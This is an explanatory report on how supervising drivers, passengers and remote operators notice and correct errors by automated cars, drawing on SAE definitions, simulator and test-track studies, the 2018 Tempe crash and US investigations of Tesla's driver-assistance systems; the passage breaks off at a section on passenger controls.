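# How passengers, drivers and remote operators detect and correct the errors of automated cars

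## What can an automated car get wrong, and who is meant to notice?

An automated car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Most privately owned ones only assist, steering and holding a speed while a person in the driver's seat stays in charge. A smaller number carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs such taxis in several American cities, and Baidu runs its Apollo service in China. Both kinds of car make mistakes, such as taking the wrong road, entering streets that the police have closed, stopping in traffic for no apparent reason, breaking traffic rules and, occasionally, hitting someone. A person then has to notice and correct the mistake, and who that is depends largely on how the designers divided the work between human and machine.

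### Who is driving

Engineers and regulators usually describe that division in terms set by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from no automation to full automation, but three arrangements matter most for correcting errors. Under *driver assistance* (Level 2 in the standard), the system steers and controls speed, while a human driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible. Under *conditional automation* (Level 3), the system does all of the driving in limited conditions, and the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must take over when alerted. In *driverless operation* (Level 4, if the car keeps to limited conditions), nobody has to stand ready to take over.

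*Driver distraction a major concern in semi-automated driving* (SAE Update, 2022) includes a chart for lay readers that sets out the human's role in plain terms. The human must "constantly supervise" driver assistance, must drive "when the feature requests" in conditional automation, and is "not driving" in a driverless car, even when sitting in the driver's seat. A driverless car may have no pedals or steering wheel. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without supervision an automated driving system, or ADS.

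These roles depend on the system's design, not on what people actually do. In SAE International's example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control manages the speed is still the driver. A car can therefore have a responsible human on board but nobody watching the road. In 2018, one such car, an Uber test vehicle with a paid safety driver, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) briefly reports that the software repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian, its emergency braking was off, and the safety driver was inattentive.

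An ADS works only within its *operating domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. A car in conditional automation that reaches the edge of this domain issues a *takeover request*, which can be elaborate. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study in which drivers could recline and sleep, the seat back rose, a red steering wheel appeared on the display, a tone sounded, and a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. If nobody responded, the car came to a standstill.

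When a driverless car cannot or should not continue, it has no driver to take over, so it tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state, ideally off the travel lane, in which it waits. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including hardware faults, a lost radio connection, flash ice, fog banks, roadworks and unruly occupants. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out that the least risky state a car can reach may still carry more risk than people would accept.

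### Five kinds of mistake

A *wrong route* is usually the mildest error. An earlier edition of SAE International's standard *J3016* (2016) leaves decisions about "whether, when and where to travel" outside the driving task, so a car can perform that task correctly and still go to the wrong place. Often, though, the car has a sensible route but fails to follow it. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) quotes a driver who described his car at complex junctions as "committing to the wrong road", at which point he would usually take over. In simulation, such errors can outnumber crashes. *TrajWAM* (2026) tested a research driving model on 220 simulated routes, and 54 runs fell short of full success. Route deviations occurred in 21 of those runs and collisions with other vehicles in 13, with some runs showing more than one fault. These counts do not show how often cars make such errors on real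 roads.

*Entry to a closed road* looks similar on a map, but roads are usually closed for a reason. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated cars in trouble, including testimony at a California hearing that driverless cars had driven through emergency scenes and into downed wires. The reports come largely from the press, hearings and city agencies, so they show what kinds of trouble people have reported but give little indication of how often each occurs.

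An *unwanted stop* may be a minimal risk condition in a bad place. According to the same survey, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the travel lanes of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. An unwanted stop may also be a software bug. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes one found in tests of the planning software in Baidu's Apollo. If the system recalculated its route just after the front of the car had crossed the line at a stop sign, it cleared its planning history, no longer treated the scene as a stop sign, and failed to drive on.

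Any passer-by could spot some *broken traffic rules*. San Francisco police pulled over one driverless car in 2022 for driving at night without headlights. It stopped, moved forward briefly after the officer had walked away, then stopped again. *Crashes* are the last type of error, and a car can make a second error during one. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had struck first.

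### Errors the car cannot report

An error's consequences determine how much it matters, but to work out who will notice it, we need to know whether the car has detected that anything is wrong.

An automated car requests a takeover, calls a remote operator or decides to pull over only after its software registers a problem, such as a sensor that has stopped responding or an object that it cannot classify with confidence. If the software mistakes a closed road for an open one, it registers no problem, so the car keeps driving and the display looks normal. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *silent failure* for a failure that comes with no explicit alert to the driver. The paper traces such failures to malfunctions, to limits that the system does not detect, and to objects that the system misclassifies or misses.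 Its example is a 2016 Tesla crash in which the car failed to identify a truck.

Several kinds of perception error can contribute to silent failures. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes, among others, missed objects, wrongly labelled objects, phantom objects that are not there, and blind regions that no sensor covers. The software cannot distinguish a road with a missed pedestrian from an empty one. Phantom objects also cause silent failures, because the software treats them as real, but the people in the car are likely to feel the result. An interviewee in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* reported sudden braking at 75 miles an hour on a freeway and had no idea what had caused it.

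Lane keeping assist nudges a car back between the lane markings, and a dashboard symbol shows the driver whether the system currently detects the markings. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving in 13 production models from three manufacturers. They compared the symbol with the confidence of an independent camera system viewing the same road and with the driver's own steering. By their estimate, the symbol showed "not detected" in only 47 percent of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive, against 80 percent for the independent system. In half of the episodes in which the independent system had low confidence, the symbol never changed.

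When the symbol gave no warning, the independent system had low confidence and the driver was not in control, the car's position in its lane varied about 60 percent more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed. The 47 percent figure needs some caution, because nobody can observe directly whether markings were perceivable at a given second. Yang and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of agreement among the three signals, assuming that each errs independently of the others. That assumption may not hold when two cameras face the same low sun. Lane keeping assist is also very different from a driverless car, so the figure should not be applied to one. Still, it shows how a working indicator can fail to inform a driver about half the time it is needed.

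Even when a car detects a possible problem and checks with a remote agent, the agent can give the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one such case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

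### Who is placed to notice

Several people may be able to catch an error, and they differ in what they see, what they can do and what others can expect of them.

| Person | What they see | What they control | What duty they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (the owner, or a paid safety driver) | The road, the mirrors and the dashboard | Steering, brakes and accelerator, at any moment | To watch constantly and correct the car |
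| Driver in conditional automation | The road, if they happen to be looking | The same controls, once they take over | To respond to a takeover request or an evident vehicle failure |
| Passenger in a driverless car | The road from a passenger's seat, and where the trip is heading | Usually no driving controls | None |
| Remote operator | Camera images and data that the car transmits | Advice or permission; in some services, driving from a distance | To answer the car's requests; further duties vary with the service and the law |
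| Police and bystanders | The car from outside, and the scene around it | Hand signals and calls for help; sometimes they can move the car | Police direct traffic; neither has a duty to supervise the car |

In conditional automation, the driver must respond to vehicle failures that affect the driving, as well as to the car's requests to take over, according to SAE's table of roles, which a law firm reproduces in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. This duty helps with a mechanical breakdown that the driver can feel, but it does little for a misread road sign, because a driver who is allowed to look away has no reason to compare the car's choices with the road.

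In the other rows, what people can see doesn't match what they can control. A passenger can see that the car is driving away from the hotel, and a police officer knows that the street is closed, but neither can steer the car. A remote operator has some influence but depends on what the car sends. SAE defines *remote assistance* as information or advice for a situation that the ADS cannot manage, while the ADS keeps control; *remote driving* means steering, braking or accelerating from elsewhere. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) treats remote monitoring as a preliminary to both, so an operator could in principle spot trouble before the car does. But the operator would have to be watching that car at that moment, and Kröger and Brettin expect that one operator may handle several vehicles at once.

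The German and Swiss rules that Kröger and Brettin describe set out part of the operator's duty, which applies once the car has stopped. An operator helping the car back into traffic must check the manoeuvres it proposes and accept or select one.

People with no formal role sometimes notice an automated car's errors. Austin's school buses have cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms, and the school district has reported multiple Waymo cars for this since the start of the 2025/2026 school year. The cameras cannot prevent the violations they record.

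### The time condition

Noticing an error helps only if enough time remains to do something about it. For any person and any error, a rescue has to satisfy a simple inequality:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the car to respond < time left before harm**

The first three terms correspond roughly to the stages of sensing, planning and acting that Shi and colleagues use to describe a remote operator's work. The fourth covers what follows the human's action, such as the braking distance. For a remote operator, the connection adds *latency*, the time messages take to travel, which delays both the picture sent to the operator and the instruction sent to the car.

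Suppose a driverless taxi keeps circling a car park. The harm is a missed appointment or flight, and it is minutes away. The passenger has time to suspect a problem, watch another lap to be sure, find a help button and explain the situation to a stranger. Even if each step is slow, the error can still be corrected in time.

If a person steps into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, the car will reach them in about 1.8 seconds. Mole and colleagues report that drivers in the laboratory take around one to two seconds to respond to a silent failure when the need to steer is obvious, and the car then needs more time to change its path or slow down. An alert supervising driver may prevent a collision, but a passenger pressing a help button will not, and neither will a remote operator who first has to learn that anything is happening.

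People tend to react more slowly when they have more time. Mole and colleagues had people in a simulator supervise a car that began to drift out of its lane at different speeds, and measured how much time remained, when they took over, before the car would leave the lane. Slower drifts were safer, but for each additional second available, people took about 0.64 seconds longer to react, so the margin grew by only about 0.36 seconds. Having to listen for target letters and count them reduced the margin by about a tenth of a second, compared with trials in which people only supervised the car.

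The time a driver has to respond also depends on whether it is counted from the first cue or from the appearance of the hazard itself. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed 48 drivers in a simulator to six silent failures each, some involving pedestrians who emerged from behind a parked car or an advertising board. The hazard, or some cue to it, was in view for 8 to 15 seconds. A driver who realises that someone might step out from behind a parked car has most of that time to prepare, whereas one who waits for the pedestrian to appear has hardly any. Although the drivers had practised on one such failure beforehand, they did not take over in 14.5 percent of the events. The mean lead time was 1.1 seconds.

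We also can't tell from the type of error alone how much time is left to correct it. A car that stops in an empty side street at night may harm nobody for an hour. But Tandon and colleagues, citing press reports, describe a driverless car that stopped in the roadway after a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to the wounded. First responders had to steer it out of the way by hand.

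## How well do drivers catch the errors of a car they supervise?

A supervising driver has a better chance of correcting an automated car's errors than anyone else, because the driver can see the road and reach the brake pedal. In experiments, most drivers step in when the car is about to hit something, but a sizeable minority don't, and some of them hit an obstacle while looking at it.

### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

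Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The car in front then swerved around a full garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car, leaving it about three seconds ahead of the XC90. Anyone watching the road had already glimpsed the obstacle from a curve, before the car in front hid it again.

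In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only a short instruction to supervise the car and to override it if they felt the need. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, one of them for almost 40. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit the obstacle, and only one driver had begun to steer by then, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the others would have reacted in time.

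The car did not brake for the remaining 76 drivers or warn them, but it reminded them to watch the road if they looked away for too long. Some of these drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Preparation | Reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | 30 | 7 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |

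Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the obstacle. The sample is small, so the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 percent, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Still, the half-hour training included a video about an obstacle that the car would not detect and the driver would have to avoid, so it should have helped if information was all that drivers lacked.

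According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers saw the obstacle but crashed because they expected the car to deal with it. One driver said afterwards that he had expected the car to brake, and that by the time he was about to brake himself it was too late. On a seven-point scale of trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, drivers who crashed averaged 6.2 and those who avoided the obstacle averaged 3.8.

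In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used the videos of the same 76 drivers to time when they first showed surprise, put their hands on the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed generally did each of these later, and some never touched the wheel. The hands-on rule did not affect the timing. All the drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

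The trust ratings are less reliable because the researchers collected them after the event. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag may say "I trusted the car" because it is the most natural explanation. The timing data are better evidence because they don't depend on drivers' memories, but by themselves they don't show whether a driver expected the car to brake or was just slow to react.

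Looking away from the road was also linked to crashing. In the third experiment, 38 percent of the drivers who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who didn't crash. A later analysis, which Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, found that 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Inattention and misplaced trust probably reinforce each other, because drivers who trust the car look at the road less and so have fewer chances to discover that their trust is misplaced.

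Experiencing one error did not ensure that drivers caught the next. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the neighbouring lane halfway through the trip, and 6 of the 16 drivers let it happen. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the garbage bag. The drivers may have regained their trust in the car by then, or they may have learned something about drifting that did not help them with the garbage bag.

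The 28 percent rate can't be assumed to hold on public roads. There was no other traffic, two researchers sat in the back, and some participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. These conditions may have made people more passive than they would be with their own family in the car. But the participants had only half an hour of faultless driving in which to become complacent, whereas an owner may have had months.

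The simulator drivers in *From Awareness to Intent* missed a smaller share of failures, but they had practised beforehand and experienced several failures in a row. Mole and colleagues write that people may detect failures faster in a laboratory than on the road, partly because the failures are repeated and there is no traffic or anything else to look at. They add that people may detect failures more slowly in a simulator that doesn't move, because they can't feel the lurch they would feel in a real car.

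### Watching for a long time

Drivers can also get worse at noticing hazards even while they keep watching the road. Psychologists call this a *vigilance decrement*, a fall in the ability to detect rare events as a monitoring task goes on. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested for it by having participants do nothing but watch for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. Participants' detection rate fell steeply, their reactions slowed, and they described the task as demanding and stressful. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that they detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning.

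In a follow-up study, some of the same researchers had 60 drivers complete another 40-minute simulated drive. This time the hazards represented situations the automation had failed to detect, such as cars stopped dangerously at junctions or intruding into the driver's lane. Drivers' accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over the drive, according to Electronics360. Performance declined in both studies, but the size of the decline depends a good deal on the task.

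Supervising a car can be tiring even when the driver does almost nothing. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews the research on *cognitive underload*, the state of someone whose task demands very little but still requires attention. A monotonous motorway and a car that steers itself easily produce it. Simulators may exaggerate the boredom, but drivers also lose vigilance in production cars. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a study of people driving a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, with and without driver assistance. Their vigilance fell further with the assistance on, though how much further varied considerably between the cars.

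The 2026 simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* measured both when drivers first looked at a hazard and when they first acted. They encountered pedestrians and other hazards by day and after dark, sometimes driving themselves and sometimes supervising a car that let them take their hands off the wheel. Most people acted in anticipation of the hazard when driving themselves. When supervising, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. But the automation significantly affected how soon they first looked at the hazard in only one case, which the researchers suspect was due to chance. Supervising drivers therefore seem to have lost time mainly between looking and acting.

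Distraction, declining vigilance and misplaced trust in the car call for different remedies. An alarm can get a driver who is looking at a phone to look back at the road. A shorter stint at the wheel might help a driver whose vigilance has fallen after 40 minutes. Neither will do much for a driver who is awake and looking at a stationary car ahead, but is confident that their own car is about to brake.

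### Why a better car is harder to supervise

Drivers form their expectations mostly from experience, and experience with a good system is misleading. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error at random, once every 10,000 miles on average, and its owner drives 1,000 miles a month. The chance of seeing no dangerous errors in six months is e^(−0.6), or about 55 percent. If engineers make the system ten times better, the chance rises to 94 percent. Nearly every owner will then have six months of experience suggesting that the car needs no supervision, even though it still needs it.

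Victor and colleagues call this an *irony of automation*, a phrase from research on industrial control: the better the automation, the less attention people pay to it and the less able they are to take over. It would be wrong to conclude that making the car better makes it more dangerous. What matters is how many errors get past both the car and the driver:

**uncaught errors per mile = errors per mile × share of errors that the driver misses**

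If drivers initially miss 28 percent of the car's errors, that share can rise at most about 3.6-fold, to 100 percent. Software that made a tenth as many errors would therefore reduce uncaught errors even if every driver stopped watching, but software that made half as many might not. This calculation assumes that the remaining errors are no worse than the ones engineers have removed.

We can't judge driving software by the crash record of supervised cars. Tesla sells a driver assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), the company counted about 6 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, against 660,164 for the average US driver. Nobody has independently audited these numbers. Even if they are right, they measure the software together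 with a human who corrects it. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year with FSD would average one major collision every 500 years, but we can tell little from that about how often the same owner would need to brake.

### The crash in Tempe

Professional safety drivers, whose whole job is to watch the car, can also fail to prevent a crash. An Uber test car had a paid safety driver at the wheel when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs and a camera facing the driver.

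| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at roughly 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers a dangerous situation, but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holds back | Looks up at the road |
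| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automated driving ends | Takes hold of the steering |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had trouble partly because it discarded the pedestrian's previous positions each time it changed its classification of her, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving into the car's path. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing, and the designers had not accounted for pedestrians in such places. Uber's engineers had deliberately added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, and they relied on the safety driver to respond to real hazards.

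The car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres from the pedestrian when it first detected her. For more than four seconds after that, it displayed no sign of trouble. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid her or at least reduce the force of the impact. A driver who looks up one second before impact does not have that time, because even drivers who are already watching usually need at least a second to respond.

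Of the mechanisms above, the Tempe crash mainly involved the safety driver taking her eyes off the road. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for failing to guard against complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely reviewed the videos from the inward-facing camera. The driver had also covered the same route many times, and most of those trips had presumably given her little reason to look up.

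### What the Tesla investigations add

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has the largest collection of crashes in which a private owner was supposed to be supervising. Most of its early investigations of these crashes concerned Autopilot, Tesla's older system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that in August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles, starting with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones.

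When the agency closed that investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It excluded about half because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was not on, or somebody else was at fault. In 211 of the other 467, the agency found that the front of the Tesla had struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. Investigators had enough detail on 109 crashes to judge when the hazard came into view. In 59 of them, more than half, a driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact and so had time to respond.

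In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. The company disagreed with NHTSA's reasoning but released a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the use of Autopilot by drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had it.

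NHTSA turned to FSD in October 2025, when it opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million vehicles over traffic violations, including driving through red lights and against the direction of traffic. The evaluation started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, said that the investigation would assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. As of November 2026, there was no public sign that the agency had upgraded or closed the investigation.

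NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone, and its software is supposed to detect when they can no longer see properly and warn the driver. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software either missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla told NHTSA that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation that could provide the basis for a recall, according to TTNews. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends.

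Glare makes a car harder to supervise because it can blind a camera facing the sun while the driver still sees well. Nothing in the car's behaviour reveals the problem until the car fails to slow down. Even a clear warning a moment before impact leaves the driver too little time to correct the error.

More crashes have come to light in 2026. In Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a resident. Police reported that the driver said he had been using driver assistance, and NHTSA opened an inquiry (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). In New Jersey, a Tesla ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths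 in partly redacted federal filings.

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends reports that nobody has yet confirmed his account from the car's data.

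We can't tell from these records how often drivers catch a Tesla's errors, because the records mostly cover the errors that drivers failed to catch. When a driver brakes in time for a red light that FSD has ignored, the event usually doesn't appear in a federal database. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's internal data may have led to under-reporting even of crashes. The investigations do show that drivers on real roads sometimes fail to respond to a hazard that has been visible for many seconds, so the failures seen on test tracks are not just an effect of the test setting.

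### Safety drivers and monitors in robotaxis

Companies that develop driverless taxis usually start with an employee in the car. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025, this employee, called a *safety monitor*, sat in the front passenger seat, and the driver's seat was empty. The monitor could order the car to stop but had no steering wheel or pedals, and so could do less than a driving instructor with a second brake pedal.

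That arrangement suits errors that stopping the car can fix, such as driving towards a closed road. It works poorly when the car has stopped on a railway crossing or is drifting towards oncoming traffic, because somebody then has to steer or accelerate. The Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports that all of Tesla's robotaxis in California still had safety drivers behind the wheel in the autumn of 2026.

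Other companies are also removing the human driver. Motional, which Hyundai backs, began offering rides through Uber in Las Vegas in March 2026 with a human behind the wheel. On 2 December it announced that it had begun carrying passengers without one. Its passengers can call a support worker through the app or a screen in the car, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

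Deciding when to remove the safety driver is difficult because a car's record with a safety driver won't necessarily predict its record without one. Understanding Robots, which describes several nearly flawless rides in San Francisco, notes that a car can drive more smoothly and confidently when a human is ready to step in. To predict how the car would do alone, a company would have to work out what would have happened without each intervention.

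A supervising driver doesn't prevent every crash. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*, a Vietnamese report on NHTSA's data, describes four crashes in September 2026 involving test versions of Tesla's Cybercab that had a steering wheel and a supervising driver. One hit another vehicle at 53 mph on a motorway in Philadelphia. Tesla redacted its descriptions of all four crashes, so outsiders can't tell whether the drivers noticed a problem, tried to correct it or had no chance to react.

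Once a car no longer carries a monitor, nobody aboard is responsible for noticing when it breaks a traffic rule. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency has not yet decided whether to grant it. A supervising driver could correct such an error by braking.

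### When the car asks the driver to take over

Mercedes-Benz began selling a car with conditional automation in Germany in 2022. When such a car issues a takeover request, the driver may have to switch from a film or an email back to driving.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the car. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, after a sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover. They were slower when holding a phone or tablet.

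If a driver needs three seconds to respond, a car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) covers 87 metres before the driver does anything, and more while it brakes. A system that allows only the average response time would give a large share of drivers too little warning, because about half will be slower than a typical driver. Zhang and colleagues found that response times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer.

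UN Regulation 157 is an international rule for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before beginning its emergency stopping manoeuvre. At 65 mph it travels 290 metres in that time, and it must keep driving itself safely throughout. If something serious breaks, it may begin stopping at once.

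Studies usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first touches the wheel, steers or brakes. That moment is easy to measure, but the driver may not yet understand the situation. A driver can grab the wheel within a second and still not know whether there is a lorry in the next lane. Steering into that lane to avoid an obstacle may then cause a worse crash than the one it avoids.

In Victor and colleagues' experiment, seven of the nine drivers who crashed despite the hands-on rule had their hands on the wheel. They were physically ready to steer but didn't, because they hadn't grasped that they needed to. A driver who has been watching a film is at a further disadvantage, because they haven't watched the road at all. It would be more useful to measure how soon drivers check their mirrors and choose a safe manoeuvre than how soon they reach for the wheel.

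Drivers supervising a car tend to respond more slowly the longer the automation has been driving. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls this a nearly universal finding. Most of the studies it covers concern driver assistance, so applying the finding to conditional automation involves some guesswork.

Drivers sometimes switch off automated steering by accident. In many cars, the driver shows that a hand is on the wheel by applying a little force to it, but slightly more force switches the automated steering off. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with Tesla drivers, one of whom found it hard to show the car that his hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off Autopilot. NHTSA's 2024 analysis includes 111 crashes in which a Tesla left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged the automated steering and thought it was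 still on.

A car that fails silently does not ask the driver to take over, and under conditional automation nobody is expected to be watching for such a failure. A conditionally automated car therefore has to be much better than an assisted one at recognising the limits of its operating domain. Digital Trends reports that China's first mandatory standard for conditional and driverless systems, which takes effect in July 2027, will set performance requirements for how they respond to hazards.

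### Cameras that watch the driver

Carmakers usually address inattention with a *driver monitoring system*, which warns drivers when their attention seems to lapse. Older systems mostly measured force on the steering wheel. Newer ones use a cabin camera to track the driver's face and eyes, and Tesla has relied mainly on such a camera since 2024.

Reminders of this kind do improve the behavior they monitor. When Victor and colleagues added them in their second experiment, no driver looked away for more than eight seconds, compared with 11 of 30 in the first. Shortly before the obstacle appeared, drivers who received reminders had their eyes on the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for those who didn't. The groups also received different instructions, so we can't attribute all of the difference to the reminders.

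Camera monitoring has weaknesses, however. Tesla's manual says it won't activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when a hat or sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, somebody filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 kilometres an hour on a Canadian highway. Digital Trends also mentions reports of owners who fooled the camera with a doll's head. Even without such tricks, it is hard to tell whether a driver is distracted. One study in the special issue on driver monitoring tested four algorithms that used glances and the car's movements. They identified the driver's state correctly about half the time when drivers weren't distracted, and one was right only 30 percent of the time when distraction was high.

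Software updates can make driver monitoring stricter or looser. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for FSD version 15, in which Tesla says that the camera will work more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, and that monitoring is now less strict in the faster driving profiles. Drivers who choose those profiles will get less prompting to watch for errors, even though their higher speed leaves them less time to correct one. Frequent false alarms do teach people to ignore the system, and that may be Tesla's reason for the change, but the notes include no evidence that the change is safe.

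Better cameras would catch more people who are asleep or looking at their phones, and that could prevent crashes like the one in Tempe. But they would not solve the problem that Victor and colleagues identified. In that study, a researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered the reminders by hand, so sunglasses or a doll's head were unlikely to defeat the monitoring. Even so, more than a quarter of the drivers hit the obstacle.

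Drivers give no reliable outward sign of whether they expect to brake themselves or expect the car to do it. Two people can look at the same stationary car with their hands in the same position, one preparing to brake and the other waiting for the automation. They look the same on camera until one of them moves, and by then there may be only a second left. However, drivers who went on to crash had more often responded slowly to earlier reminders or stared fixedly at the centre of the road. A monitoring system could treat these as warning signs, but researchers would first have to show that they predict crashes in drivers outside the group originally studied.

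Another approach is to change what the driver expects. The special issue on driver monitoring describes an experiment in which the assistance system's driving style, from defensive to aggressive, affected how likely people were to take over in an emergency. Victor and colleagues recommend designing cars either to not rely on the driver at all or to keep the driver visibly in charge by sharing the steering throughout. Shared steering sacrifices some of the comfort people buy these systems for, but a driver who is already steering doesn't have to work out whether to take over.

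The new display in version 15 of Tesla's FSD shows a generated video of the surroundings, with arrows for the turns that FSD plans to make. This should help drivers catch a wrong turn before the car makes it. It should help less with a missed obstacle. According to Tesla, the network that drives the car also produces the picture, so an object that the network overlooks may be missing from the picture too. To notice this, the driver would have to compare the screen with the road, and would spend part of the time looking away from the road.

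## What can passengers in a driverless car notice and do?

The only people aboard a driverless taxi are its passengers, who usually sit in the back. They have no duty to watch the road, and many don't. Passengers who do watch have some advantages over the software. They know where they meant to go, and they can understand a police officer shouting at the car. But they mostly lack a quick way to act on what they notice.

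### What the controls do

A screen in each Waymo shows the route and a simplified picture of the traffic around the car. Waymo designed this screen to help passengers understand what the car is doing, according to *Learn More*, a page from the public education campaign Let's Talk Self-Driving.

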